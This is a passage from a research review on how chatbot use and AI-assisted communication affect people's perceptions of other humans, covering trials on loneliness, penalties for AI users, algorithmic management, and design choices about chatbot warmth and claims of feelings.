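In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025), 89 people talked about personal and social matters with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot or Pi for at least 10 minutes a day over five weeks. Another 60 used the internet and AI as they normally would. Attachment to AI rose by 33 percentage points more in the first group, and the empathy people saw in AI rose by 26 points more.

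Chandra and colleagues also gave everyone the Liking People Scale, which measures how much someone enjoys spending time with others. Scores rose by 5.4% among the chatbot users and by 2.2% in the other group. Only the rise among chatbot users was statistically reliable, but the chatbots' effect is measured by the difference between the groups, which could have been due to chance. The confidence interval for that difference ran from −0.9 to 7.2 percentage points, so the chatbots are unlikely to have substantially reduced liking. At the end, both groups strongly disagreed that their use of AI had caused problems with other people.

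This is the closest any of the trials comes to measuring how users see people in general. However, a person can enjoy company more and still attribute less feeling to others than before. The comparison group was also free to use AI, which would have narrowed any difference between the groups.

The largest trial so far did find harm. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked a random half of a large sample of French adults to have a personal conversation with an AI at least once a day for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. Those who talked to an AI became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed, and they ate dinner alone more often. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) puts the sample at 12,365 and includes Fréget's suggestion that such conversations may sometimes reinforce grievances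 or prolong rumination, making people less inclined to go out or call somebody. Participants still found the conversations pleasant.

These results are compatible with the null result for Replika. The plan for the French trial, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), assumed that about 4,000 people per group would remain at the end, enough to detect an effect of 0.06 standard deviations. The Replika trial could reliably detect only effects at least about seven times as large. The tasks also differed. French participants had to discuss their feelings, goals and concerns, while Replika users could chat about anything.

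Thinking about one's problems every day might lower anyone's mood, even without an AI. Kirk and colleagues found that people who discussed emotional topics with AI ended the month in slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people who discussed politics with it. A third French group that wrote about the same concerns in a diary would have helped separate the AI's effect from the topic's.

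In a smaller trial by Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues, 296 first-semester students spent two weeks texting a supportive chatbot, texting another student, or writing short journal entries (beSpacific, *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*). The chatbot improved students' mood, but only those who texted another student were less lonely at the end (UBC News, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 2026).

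The chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners, yet students were more likely to show empathy in return when talking to a person. Li told UBC News that with a chatbot "you never have the chance to give something back". Because responding to someone's troubles requires noticing them, people who talk mostly to chatbots may get less practice at thinking about what another person feels, although Li's team did not test this.

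### Nobody asked about other people's minds

None of the six trials above measured users' views of how much other people can think or feel, or of how much other people count morally. No other published study of weeks-long chatbot use appears to have done so either. The table shows the closest measure in each trial and the smallest effect the trial had an 80% chance of detecting, by the formula above. Trials that adjusted for people's first answers could detect somewhat smaller effects than the table shows.

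| Trial | Length | Smallest detectable d | Closest measure of how users saw or dealt with other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guingrich and Graziano | 3 weeks | 0.45 | Satisfaction with friends and relatives |
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | 0.22, between two of the three formats | Amount of socializing |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | 0.15, between warm and cold versions | Social connectedness |
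| Chandra and colleagues | 5 weeks | 0.47 | Liking People Scale |
| Fréget and colleagues | 4 weeks | 0.06 | Satisfaction with partner, family and friends |
| Li and colleagues | 2 weeks | 0.40 | Loneliness |

The omission is striking because some of the researchers already had suitable questions. Guingrich and Graziano asked Replika users whether Replika could feel pain, fear and love, and whether it could plan and act morally. They asked the other group the same questions about word games, but they didn't ask either group about another person.

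Loneliness and how much mind people see in others can also change independently. A man who eats alone more often may still believe his friends feel as much as ever, and may even think about their feelings more because he misses them. The French results therefore show that daily AI conversations can reduce contact between people, but not that those people came to seem less human.

### What fades and what builds up

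People partly get used to a warm chatbot. In the first session of the trial by Kirk and colleagues, users rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 0-to-100 scale. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points, because users found the warm versions less engaging than before and the cold ones more engaging. The warm versions' effect on mood shrank too. Guingrich and Graziano describe an earlier study in which 118 people had seven short chats with a bot called Mitsuku over three weeks and became less attracted to it and less open with it. These results fit Heyselaar's view that social responses to a technology fade with familiarity.

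Attachment followed a different course. By the end of the month, users in the trial by Kirk and colleagues reported more sadness about finishing their conversations. The increase came mainly in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access. When the study ended, 44% chose to say goodbye to the AI even though it took extra time. Their odds of doing so were twice those of people who had talked to it only once. About 23% came to want the AI more while liking it less.

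Using the warm versions for a month made people more inclined to believe that AI can feel, but a single conversation had no detectable effect. Kirk and colleagues conclude that people need repeated interactions before they generalize from one AI to AI systems as a whole. However, the people who had one conversation answered these questions a month later, so their beliefs may have changed on the day and then returned to normal. If so, repetition sustained the change rather than causing it.

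Some changes happen early and then persist. Users in the same trial decided within the first week whether the AI was more like a tool or a friend, and their views then stayed fairly stable. In the study by Chandra and colleagues, the groups differed in how empathic they thought AI was, and this difference also did not widen detectably from week to week.

Chatbot use can even have opposite effects after minutes and after weeks. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) found that people repeatedly felt less lonely just after using a companion chatbot over the course of a week. French participants felt lonelier after a month. The two groups used different AI systems under different instructions, so the comparison is loose, but a momentary benefit does not guarantee a lasting one. Likewise, the momentary harms found in experiments on dehumanization may not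 last.

The explanations for those harms predict different patterns over time. If people seem less human because an emotional machine is fresh in the user's mind, the effect should be strongest just after a chat and weaker the next morning, however many weeks the person has used the chatbot. If users are learning blunt habits, as Gu and colleagues suggest, the effect should grow over weeks and persist after a day without the chatbot. A trial could distinguish these explanations by testing some participants right after a conversation and others a day later, in both the first week and the last.

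### Heavy users choose themselves

People who talk to chatbots for hours a day would probably show the largest effects, but they are the hardest to study. Fang and colleagues found an association between heavy use and loneliness, which has at least two possible explanations. Heavy use may isolate people, or isolated people may use chatbots more. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* describes a possible vicious circle in which people with few social ties turn to AI companions and then see even less of other people.

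Following the same people over time shows which change tends to come first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) tracked more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. As Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, loneliness seemed to lead people to chatbots, and chatbot use predicted more loneliness. With a broader measure of social connection, only the first of these two links was statistically reliable. The survey also cannot rule out a common cause. After a divorce, for example, someone might start using a chatbot within weeks and feel the full loneliness only months later.

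Dropout is another problem. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 active users of Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because users interacted less with other people. The researchers applied a statistical correction for the 63% who did not return, but such corrections depend on assumptions about why people leave. Users might have lost interest in the survey because their lives had improved or because their lives had fallen apart. Like the trials, both surveys were about loneliness and well-being rather than how people see other people's minds.

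Self-selection would distort research on mind perception in the same way. Someone who finds other people shallow and unfeeling has a reason to prefer a chatbot. Heavy users would then report seeing less mind in people when surveyed, even if the chatbot had changed nobody's opinion.

Random assignment solves this problem but creates another, because most people in the trials would not have chosen a companion chatbot. Four weeks after the Replika trial, Guingrich and Graziano asked 130 participants whether they had kept up their daily task. Only 22% of the Replika users had, compared with 62% of the word-game players. The trial therefore mostly measured how ten minutes a day with Replika affects people who don't much want to continue. It provides little evidence about the 14 people who did continue, who are too few to analyse separately.

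One solution is to recruit people who already use companion chatbots heavily and pay a random half of them to stop for a month. If chatbots make other people seem less human, and the effect wears off, those who stopped should rate a stranger as more capable of feeling than those who carried on do. A null result would be harder to interpret, because habits formed over years may outlast a month's break.

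## How AI changes the way its users, workers and suspected bots are seen

The experiments and trials described so far looked for changes in people who had talked to an AI or read about one. But AI can also affect how people see someone else who uses it, even if they haven't used it themselves. A friend may seem less sincere because their apology is labeled as AI-assisted, and a worker may seem less skilled because an algorithm assigns their tasks.

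### People who ask an AI for advice

*Extended artificial intelligence aversion* (Dang and Liu, 2024) reports eight preregistered studies in which 2,317 people read about someone who sought advice from either an AI or a human. Participants rated the person who turned to an AI as less human, especially on human nature traits, the ones people are denied in mechanistic dehumanization.

The online supplement, *Extended AI Aversion*, describes ordinary scenarios. In one, a manager called James has either an algorithm or a recruitment specialist assess job applicants' videos. In others, someone called Zhang asks either ChatGPT or an expert about a wedding gift, asks either ChatGPT or a professor what to read for an art history essay, or gets a diagnosis from either an algorithm or a doctor. It gives full results for these three studies.

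| Scenario | Participants | Human nature: asked AI / asked human | Human uniqueness: asked AI / asked human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wedding gift | 250 | 5.26 / 6.05 | 5.52 / 6.01 |
| Art history essay | 300 | 5.22 / 5.76 | 5.42 / 5.73 |
| Medical diagnosis | 297 | 5.41 / 5.70 | 5.71 / 5.74 |

The differences in ratings of human nature on the seven-point scale correspond to a d of roughly 1.0, 0.7 and 0.5. Most of the effects Kim and McGill found on ratings of strangers were smaller.

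However, the scoring makes these differences hard to interpret. The human nature traits were friendly, sociable, trusting, impatient, impulsive and jealous. Dang and Liu reverse-scored the three faults, so a less jealous person counts as more human, even though someone who sees an AI user as machine-like should think the user less prone to jealousy. Dislike of AI users alone would also lower the score on every item. The data are public, so other researchers could check whether ratings of jealousy rose or fell.

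In the study about James, 200 participants also wrote about what he thinks and feels. Those who read that he used an algorithm wrote fewer words about competence, but about as many about warmth. Their trait ratings were not detectably related to any kind of word they used, including words about agency and experience. The two measures were supposed to capture similar things, so this is a reason to doubt at least one of them.

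Another problem with the comparison is that emailing a professor is itself sociable and trusting, which may have raised Zhang's scores on those traits. A third version, in which Zhang uses a library catalogue, would show whether turning to AI makes a person seem less human or turning to a human makes them seem more human.

Dang and Liu attribute the effect to people feeling less similar to AI users. In the wedding study, participants who disliked AI felt much less similar to Zhang when Zhang used ChatGPT (by 1.27 points), while those who liked it felt only slightly less similar (by 0.32 points). Disapproval also contributed, since participants' ratings of how appropriate it was to choose the gift this way accounted for at least as much of the effect as similarity did.

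Describing the AI as more humanlike reduced the effect. In one study, participants who read that ChatGPT understands complex emotions as well as humans do saw its user, Zhang, as more human than other participants did. Kim and McGill found that emotional machines made strangers seem less human, but those strangers had nothing to do with the machine. Zhang had chosen to consult ChatGPT, so participants may have judged that choice, since asking a perceptive adviser about a friend's wedding seems more considerate than asking a crude one.

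Participants were less willing to help Zhang with the art history project if Zhang had used ChatGPT (4.73 against 5.17 out of 7). In the medical scenario, they rated a patient diagnosed by an algorithm lower on human nature than one who had seen a doctor, but they were just as willing to help.

### Paying to punish AI users

Some people will give up money to penalize AI users. In the first part of an experiment in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (Niszczota and Grützner, 2026), people earned up to £1 by counting emojis in five pictures, and most of them could look up the answers from Google's Gemini. Another 491 people then received 40 pence each. They could keep it or spend some of it to destroy the first group's earnings, and each penny spent destroyed five.

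On average, participants destroyed 36% of the bonus of workers who had used the AI for all five pictures. The more a worker had used the AI, the more participants destroyed. All of these workers had given five correct answers, so participants were not punishing poor work. Niszczota and Grützner think participants saw the money as unearned.

They did not ask how human the workers seemed, and punishing workers is poor evidence that participants saw them as having less of a mind. A participant who takes money from a worker for cheating presumably believes that the worker chose to cheat.

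Participants also destroyed more money when a worker merely said they hadn't used the AI than when the software's records confirmed it. So people who did the work themselves can lose out because others don't believe them.

### Messages written with AI help

Using AI and seeming to use it can have opposite effects. In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023) had 219 pairs of people discuss a policy issue by text message. The app offered some of them "smart replies", short suggested answers they could send with a tap. Participants did not know whether their partner had this option or which messages came from it. On average, about 14% of messages were smart replies.

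The researchers could not randomly assign how often people used smart replies, but they randomly assigned who could use them. Partners with and without the option should otherwise have been alike, so if those with it received better ratings, smart replies were probably the cause. The researchers scaled up this difference in ratings to estimate the effect of actual use. They found that people felt closer to partners who used more smart replies and considered those partners more cooperative.

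After the conversation, participants guessed how often their partner had used smart replies. The more use they suspected, the less cooperative they thought the partner was and the less close they felt to them, even after the researchers accounted for actual use. Their guesses correlated only weakly with actual use (0.22).

The researchers did not assign suspicion at random, so it may not have caused the low ratings. Someone whose partner had been curt might have decided afterwards that the replies were automatic. To test whether the belief itself lowers ratings, researchers have to show everyone the same message and tell only some of them that AI helped write it.

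In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) asked 280 people to imagine organizing a neighbourhood event with a friend called John, who then sent them a message. Half saw a label saying that AI had helped write parts of it.

| John's message | Warmth without label, 1 to 7 | Warmth with label |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
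| Brag | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

The AI label made John seem much less warm when he gave thanks or apologized, but had no detectable effect when he bragged or blamed the participant. Khadpe and colleagues conclude that an AI label makes a message weaker evidence of the sender's character, whether the message is kind or unkind. If the label had made John seem like a machine, he should have seemed colder whatever he wrote. But each group had only about 35 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate drop in warmth for brags and blame.

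Participants' explanations also suggest that they did not see John as unfeeling. The most common explanation was that he needed help finding the right words, and only 9 of the 145 reasons concerned a lack of regard for the other person. The label did, however, make John seem less competent.

An apology is especially sensitive to AI use because its value depends on the sender's remorse. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), one reader questioned the sincerity of an apology letter of which AI had written only 10%. This reader doubted that the sender was sorry on this occasion. Doubting that the sender can feel sorry at all would be a much bigger step, and only that would mean seeing the sender as having less of a mind.

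### When people don't know who is human

Fluent AI also makes people unsure whether a partner is human. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues studied this with 3,552 people in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (PNAS Nexus, 2025). Of these, 2,905 played five games about fairness, trust, cooperation and coordination. In each game, ChatGPT could decide for one of the two players. That player still received the money, so treating ChatGPT badly cost a human money.

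Some players made two decisions in each of five games, one to use if they faced a human's choice and one to use if they faced ChatGPT's. They treated ChatGPT worse in all five.

| Decision | Toward a human | Toward ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the other player with money | 74% | 62% |
| Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Average offer when dividing 10 units | 4.81 | 4.53 |

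Other players made a single decision without knowing who or what had decided for their partner. They behaved as if they were dealing with a human. Dvorak and colleagues combined all decisions into an index of how much the decisions benefited the players. The index was 0.69 toward humans, 0.65 toward ChatGPT and 0.71 toward unknown partners.

This is surprising because players expected others to use ChatGPT, and partners handed over about 41% of decisions to it when they could do so secretly. If players had averaged their behavior toward humans and ChatGPT, weighted by that proportion, the index would have been about 0.67 (0.59 × 0.69 + 0.41 × 0.65). They apparently gave unknown partners the benefit of the doubt.

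However, the design may have encouraged the difference. Players who decided separately for a human and for ChatGPT may have felt they were supposed to treat the two differently, while those with an unknown partner had no such prompt. The games also had no feedback or repeated rounds, so nobody could become suspicious of a particular partner. The researchers asked how trustworthy and cooperative players found the AI, but not how much the person behind it could feel.

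Conversations give people more to be suspicious about. Another 647 people tried to tell ChatGPT's decisions in five games from human ones. They mostly did no better than chance from the decisions alone, but did better in four of the games when they also saw written reasons, because ChatGPT's were more technical. The researchers used an early version of ChatGPT, and newer models may be harder to recognize.

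Suspecting a particular person of using AI is associated with a much larger penalty. *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman, 2024) reports three experiments in which participants read press releases by fictional freelancers. Participants rated their likelihood of hiring the freelancer at around 70 to 80 out of 100 when they did not suspect AI use, and at about 40 when they strongly suspected it. They may have suspected AI because they disliked the writing, so suspicion may not have caused the whole difference. Their reluctance also may not reflect doubt about the freelancer's humanity, since a client has little reason to pay for text that a chatbot could produce for free.

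### Workers whom algorithms manage

Companies use algorithms to assign tasks, monitor work and rate performance. This can lower pay, increase surveillance or eliminate jobs, but these harms are separate from seeing workers as less human. A company can replace a cashier with a machine without anyone doubting that the cashier has feelings, and a boss may overlook the thoughts and feelings of an employee who is well paid and has a secure job.

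The most relevant evidence concerns how workers see one another. In five preregistered field and laboratory studies, Armin Granulo, Sara Caprioli, Christoph Fuchs and Stefano Puntoni found that people became less inclined to help other workers when an algorithm did a manager's tasks, even if a human manager was also involved. They attribute this to objectification, which HackerNoon's *The Human Toll of Algorithmic Management* describes as seeing coworkers more as tools than as humans with emotions and individuality.

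Objectification is close to mechanistic dehumanization, but a person can treat a colleague as a means to an end and still know that the colleague can suffer. Work also encourages objectification without any AI. *Objectification at Work* reports that working adults objectified others more in work interactions than in other interactions, based on 2,300 observations in daily life. People objectified others less when the researchers nudged them to think less calculatively. So a human manager who ranks everyone on a spreadsheet might have much the same effect as an algorithm.

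Jago, Raveendhran and colleagues (2024) propose that people infer a worker's status, or place in a hierarchy, partly from whether a human or an algorithm manages that worker. According to Darden Ideas to Action's *Robots at the Helm*, their five experiments also tested whether a colleague's work seems more routine when the boss is an AI. An observer who thinks so may believe that the job allows the colleague fewer decisions, but still think the colleague is capable of making them.

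Studies of how workers respond to AI managers have had mixed results. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes five preregistered studies in which participants with AI managers felt they had lower status and reported more negative emotions. In some of these studies, a manager based on the language model GPT-3 gave live instructions. The review also describes a field experiment on an online work platform that found no significant differences between AI and human management in performance, motivation, perceived fairness or willingness to continue.

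Workers may also feel that their employer doesn't see them as people. Psychologists call this feeling organizational dehumanization, and *Perceived algorithmic evaluation and job satisfaction among older employees* distinguishes it from disliking one's job. Surveys can measure it by asking workers whether the organization treats them as interchangeable tools. But workers can be wrong about what their managers think, so these surveys provide little evidence of how managers see them.

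There is much less evidence about managers. *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards*, a review of AI's risks at work, suggests that if humanlike AI makes people seem less human by comparison, managers may treat workers differently. Kim and McGill's participants became less opposed to harsh treatment of employees after seeing an emotional machine, but they were members of the public with no staff to manage.

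AI can also hide workers completely. In *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of ‘AI’*, the linguist Emily Bender (2024) points out that many AI systems depend on people who label data or step in when the software fails. Online platforms identify these workers by number, and clients can send them tasks through the same kind of interface that programmers use to call software. Bender argues that this encourages clients to treat them as interchangeable components. A researcher could test this by showing clients the same person's work with either an ID number or a name and photograph, then asking what they think the worker can feel. Keeping pay and monitoring the same would rule them out as explanations for any difference.

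### Who gets called robotic

Autistic people are among those who risked being compared to machines before chatbots existed. In *I Hadn't Thought About That*, Rizvi, Bolds and colleagues (2025) argue that humanlike AI may reinforce the comparison. They interviewed 16 researchers, designers and engineers who build robots, chatbots and similar systems, and asked them what makes a system seem human or robotic.

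One participant found text-only communication "overly robotic". Another thought advice in a monotone would make a bot seem less human, and others treated emotional expression as central to being human. Rizvi and colleagues note that many autistic people prefer text because it is clearer and involves less social pressure, and that others often call autistic people robotic because of how they communicate. Twelve of the 16 participants had not considered the needs of neurodivergent users, whose minds work differently from what society treats as typical, as in autism or ADHD.

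The participants were describing machines, so the study does not show that they see autistic people as less human, or that AI has made the stereotype more common. Sixteen interviews can reveal an assumption but are too few to show how many designers share it. The concern is that users will learn from products to associate being human with a warm tone and an expressive face, which would disadvantage anyone who communicates differently.

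The label also wrongly implies that misunderstandings between autistic and non-autistic people come from a lack of feeling in autistic people. Rizvi and colleagues cite research in which autistic people had good rapport with one another, which suggests that the misunderstandings arise from differences on both sides. Psychologists call this the double empathy problem.

Suspicion of AI use can put similar pressure on writers. In the preface to the dissertation *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI*, Rizvi (2025), who is neurodivergent, describes deliberately using simpler language to sound more "human". This one account shows that the fear of an accusation can change how someone writes, but not how common this is.

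Suspicion of using AI also falls on groups that are not marginalized. Kadoma and colleagues found that participants suspected male freelancers more often than female ones (42.2% against 35.3%). They also suspected freelancers with East Asian names and photographs more often than White American ones (42.0% against 35.1%), but this difference was no longer reliable once the analysis included writing style. The study found no detectable difference between Black and White freelancers. Participants may have assumed that men like technology and that people with East Asian names need help with English. Neither assumption implies that someone lacks feelings, so the people suspected of using AI may not be the people seen as machine-like.

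### Are people "stochastic parrots"?

In 2021 Bender and three colleagues coined the term "stochastic parrot" for a language model that strings words together according to probabilities, without reference to their meaning. Bender says people now often ask, "How do I know that you're not just a stochastic parrot?" She considers the question part of a wider pattern of dehumanization, and refuses to talk to anyone who won't accept her humanity as a starting point.

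Bender's definition of dehumanization is broader than the one psychologists usually measure. It covers failing to perceive someone as fully human, acting in ways that express or assert that they are not, and being subjected to such acts. Under this definition, being fully human means having all human rights, having an inner life and a point of view as much as anyone else does, and being welcome as one's full self.

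People often compare the brain to a computer, and they also describe computers as brains. Drawing on work by Baria and Cross, Bender argues that this metaphor leads us to overrate computers and underrate people. It also places reason above emotion, which favours people who seem more like machines. Anyone who poses the question about parrots goes further and asks a person to prove that they have an inner life.

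Bender's most serious example involves disabled people. The AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas discussed the writings of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, to argue that forming concepts doesn't require any particular sense, so language models might form them too. Bender objects that this likens Deafblind people, because of their disability, to something plainly not human.

A more charitable reading of the argument is that if Keller formed concepts without sight or hearing, lacking those senses cannot by itself rule out concepts in a machine. This reasoning depends on Keller having had a rich mental life. It does not require her to have resembled a language model in any other way, although a reader could still find the comparison demeaning.

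More generally, a mechanistic account of thought need not deny anyone moral standing. If neuroscientists discovered that people choose their words largely by prediction, pain would still hurt as much. A doctor who explains a toothache in terms of nerve signals still has a reason to treat it. Ordinary judgments seem to fit this view, since Gray and colleagues found that people's reluctance to harm a character correlated mainly with how capable of feeling they thought it was.

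*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) offers some support for this reply by treating personhood as a set of obligations that society confers. On that view, a discovery about the brain would not by itself cancel anyone's rights. But the paper also warns that society can change these obligations, and that extending personhood to AI could devalue humans. Comparing themselves with machines may lead people to care less about one another, even if it gives them no good reason to.

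The reply also works better for mechanistic theories than for the phrase "stochastic parrot". Saying that a brain makes predictions leaves open whether the person understands and means what they say, whereas a stochastic parrot by definition does neither. Someone who seriously calls a person a stochastic parrot is therefore denying part of that person's agency, even if they accept that the person can feel pain.

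## What the findings mean for designing an AI's character

Developers decide a chatbot's character, including how warmly it talks, whether it says it has feelings and how it responds to insults. No published experiment appears to have varied a chatbot's character and then measured how much mind its users saw in other people. Designers therefore have to extrapolate from studies of related questions, such as how much mind people see in the AI itself.

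### Two sets of advice

Gu and colleagues, who worry that people will pick up blunt habits from chatbots, make five proposals. They think an assistant should:

- stay neutral, without acting like a servant, when users give blunt commands
- respond to demeaning or exploitative prompts calmly but firmly, instead of silently complying
- point out when a request is uncivil
- be respectful without flattering users or agreeing with them for no good reason
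- make clear that it is a machine, especially when it uses emotional language or hands the user over to a person

They want to protect the way people talk to one another, and do not think politeness toward a machine matters in itself. They acknowledge that nobody knows whether such an assistant would reduce the problem, worsen it or have unintended effects.

Kim and McGill worry that people will put humans and machines in the same category. They advise companies to emphasize the differences, for example by explaining that an AI's emotional abilities differ in kind from a person's. According to LSE's summary, they also advise promoting abilities that humans lack. When a chatbot hands a customer over to an employee, they suggest that the company tell the customer they are about to deal with a real person like themselves. They, too, say that this needs testing.

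Both teams want a clear handover, but their advice conflicts elsewhere. An assistant that objects to insults seems to have a point of view, which may make it seem more like a person. A designer who follows Gu and colleagues could therefore blur the boundary that Kim and McGill want to keep clear.

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* provides some evidence of this problem. In four experiments, 2,702 people read about Corion, a fictional assistant. In the first experiment, some read that Corion could turn itself on and choose its own goals, while others read that it could not. Those who read that it could rated its capacity to sense and feel about 30 points higher on a 100-point scale (d = 1.30), although the description was about independence rather than feelings.

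In two later experiments, participants were also told explicitly whether Corion could feel. Corion's independence then had a much smaller effect on how sentient it seemed (d ≈ 0.25). This suggests that an assistant can be assertive without seeming much more sentient, as long as users know whether it can feel. But the participants had to accept the description as fact, whereas users can doubt what a chatbot tells them about itself.

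### Emotional warmth

Kim and McGill's experiments are the main reason to worry about warmth, but none of their participants talked to an AI. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* tested real conversations, mostly about everyday topics such as food. The researchers gave some versions of the chatbot a name, a human icon, informal language and uneven reply times. They also varied its sociability, which included showing empathy and asking follow-up questions.

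People rated the version with both sets of features 0.39 points more humanlike on a five-point scale than the version with neither, but not detectably more conscious. They also wrote more to it (d = 0.25), but did not trust it with more money in a game with real stakes.

An earlier survey by the same team helps explain this. After a short chat, 1,100 people in ten countries described what had made the chatbot seem human or not. About 32% mentioned how the conversation flowed and 23% how fast it replied, but fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. Yet when people were asked directly to rate the chatbot's consciousness, 75% chose the "conscious" side of the scale. Many users may not think about whether a chatbot has a mind until someone asks. If so, a friendly tone may change their view of humans less than Kim and McGill's descriptions did.

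The chatbot in these studies had instructions not to claim human characteristics. The warmest versions in the trial by Kirk and colleagues claimed to have lived experience and made AI seem more conscious. This comparison suggests that claims about an inner life matter more than a warm tone, although the studies also differed in length and model.

Removing warmth would disappoint many users. In the ten-country survey, 76% wanted AI to be more humanlike than the chatbot they had just used. Preferences also vary between countries. Humanlike features made Brazilians more likely to see the chatbot as a friend, while a humanlike design with little sociability made Japanese participants less inclined to use it again. Only about 100 people in each country used each version, so the evidence for these differences is tentative.

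Researchers could test whether warmth itself affects how people see others by comparing two chatbots that give the same advice and make no claims about feelings, but differ in whether their tone is warm. They could then ask users how much a particular stranger can feel.

### Claims about having feelings

Telling people that an AI has feelings has a large effect on how they see it. In the second Corion experiment, some participants read that the AI had felt intense pleasure when a cool breeze lowered the temperature of the room, and others read that it had felt nothing. The first group rated its sentience at 69 out of 100, and the second group rated it at 6. The first group was also slightly more inclined to think that considerations of fairness apply to AI (d = 0.26). If Kim and McGill are right that seeing more mind in AI leads people to see less in humans, this is a good reason for an AI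 not to claim feelings.

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, reached a similar conclusion for a different reason in his August 2025 essay *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*. He expected many people to believe that AI is conscious when it merely seems so, and to campaign for its rights and welfare. He argued that companies should build AI that presents itself only as AI and does not claim to feel emotions such as shame or jealousy.

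The opposing concern is that some AI systems may have feelings, now or in the future. Training such a system to deny them would make it say something false and make any suffering harder to notice. In January 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a new "constitution", which describes how its model Claude should think and behave. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*, reports that the document allows for the possibility that Claude has "some kind of consciousness or moral status". In a passage quoted by The Decoder, Anthropic writes that it is unsure whether Claude is a moral patient, meaning a being with moral standing, but takes the question seriously enough to be cautious. According to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*, the company wants neither to overstate nor to dismiss this possibility.

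Suleyman and Anthropic disagree less about chatbots' behaviour than this may suggest. A company can be unsure whether its model has feelings and still not want it to tell users that it does. Suleyman and Anthropic differ more on whether a company should consider that possibility when deciding how to treat the model.

### A side effect of suppressing the claims

Training a model to deny having a mind may also change its answers about other beings. In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs and values*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) asked three small open models, one from Meta's Llama family and two from Google's Gemma family, how much mind various things have. They then changed each model's internal activity in two ways and asked again.

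One change removed a pattern of activity that makes the model refuse harmful requests. The researchers used this to estimate how the model would answer without safety training. The other change added a pattern that occurs when the model says it is conscious.

| Average mind attributed, 0 to 10 | Standard model | Refusal pattern removed | Consciousness pattern added | 500 Americans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
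| The model itself | 2.17 | 4.77 | 7.04 | – |
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 4.39 | 6.95 | 2.57 |
| Other technology | 1.88 | 3.66 | 6.82 | 1.86 |
| Natural things, such as the ocean | 2.26 | 4.33 | 6.99 | 2.36 |
| Animals | 4.04 | 5.59 | 7.54 | 6.25 |
| Humans | 7.00 | 7.57 | 7.11 | – |

The standard models attributed much less mind to animals than people did. Removing the refusal pattern raised their ratings of animals by about 1.5 points. Their ratings of humans rose by 0.57 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.30). Kim and colleagues conclude that safety training leaves the minds that models attribute to humans largely intact. But the study used only three questions about humans, so the result does not rule out a moderate change. After the removal, the models were about as good as before at working out what characters in a story know or believe.

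Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their study does not establish that suppressing claims to consciousness caused the low ratings of animals. Removing the refusal pattern makes a model more compliant in general, which may also make it agree more readily that things have minds. Restoring the claims would not be a good remedy. The standard models' ratings of chatbots, technology and natural things were already close to people's, whereas the models with the added consciousness pattern rated technology at 6.82, when people rated it at 1.86.

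The study tested only models' answers and included no users. Someone who asks one of these models whether fish suffer might get a more dismissive answer, but the study did not test whether this would change their opinion of fish, let alone of other people. Still, developers who train a model not to claim feelings can easily check whether its answers about animals and humans have changed too.

A chatbot could also neither claim nor deny having feelings. It could discuss the subject only if a user asks, and then say that researchers disagree about whether AI can feel. Researchers have not yet tested whether users would see less mind in such a chatbot than in one that claims feelings, or more than in one that denies them.

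### Looking and sounding like a machine

Gu and colleagues suggest giving AI systems voices, styles or visual interfaces that are deliberately unlike a human's, so that users don't confuse them with people. Kim and McGill advise promoting superhuman abilities, based mainly on their experiment in which X-ray vision reversed the effect of a dancing robot. They also cite a study by Mende and colleagues in which humanlike service robots made customers uncomfortable. Customers did less to try to compensate for that discomfort when they were reminded that the robots were machines. The study supports using reminders to put customers at ease, but it did not test how human the employees seemed.

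Presenting AI as a machine may not make people see less mind in it. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues showed people one of three videos, each under five minutes long, that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. A fourth group watched no video. All 470 participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities.

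| Average rating, 1 to 7 | Companion video | The other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 capacities | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive, such as remembering | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological, such as feeling tired | 1.14 | 1.12 |

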